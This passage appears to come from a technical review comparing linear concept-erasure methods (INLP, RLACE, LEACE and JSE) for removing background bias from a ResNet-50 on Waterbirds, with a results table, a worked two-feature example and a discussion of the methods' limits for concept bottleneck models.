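Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with three methods that identify only the background, using a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The share of birds on their usual background was 90% in the training images and 50% in the test images. The first method, INLP, is the repeated null-space projection that Kumar and colleagues criticised. RLACE learns a projection that keeps a linear classifier from predicting the concept, and LEACE computes an erasure that provably keeps all linear classifiers from predicting it.

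| Method | Accuracy on the two common groups | Accuracy on the two rare groups | Worst group, average over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4%, 75.5% | 92.9%, 96.1% | 57.4% |
| JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

The older methods reversed the bias. After erasure, the classifiers did better on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water than on birds in their usual places. The 100 photographs show how this can happen. If the embedding consists of just $b$ and $w$, a feature that no linear classifier can use to predict the background must be uncorrelated with $w$ in the training images. Since $b$ correlates with $w$ at 0.8, the only such features are multiples of $b - 0.8w$. The value of $b - 0.8w$ is 1.8 for a waterbird on land but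 only 0.2 for a waterbird on water, where a little noise is enough to cause a mistake. JSE would remove $w$ itself and leave $b$, which is 1 in both cases.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE so that the erasure also preserves the embedding's covariance with the task label. This should protect useful features that LEACE might discard from a large embedding. In the two-feature example, however, it would leave the same $b - 0.8w$, because no other combination of the features is uncorrelated with the background.

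JSE's advantage depends on its assumption that the bird and the background occupy perpendicular directions. If the true directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, erasing the background shortens the bird direction to 80% of its length. If the similarity is 0.9, erasing the background shortens it to 44%. JSE did no better than LEACE and RLACE on a language task in which the spurious feature was a pair of exclamation marks, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that the features overlapped in the embedding.

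JSE also needs a class label and a background label for every training image, and a language-generated bottleneck was meant to avoid much of that labelling. CLIP's "water" scores could replace the background labels, but then the method would erase whatever those scores actually measure. The erasure applies to every class, so it would be the wrong edit for a model that has to recognise both gulls and beaches.

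Removing a linear direction is enough only if the layers after it are linear. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. The final layers of Label-free CBM and post-hoc CBM are linear, but those of f-CBM and CHOQOLATE are not and might recover the background.
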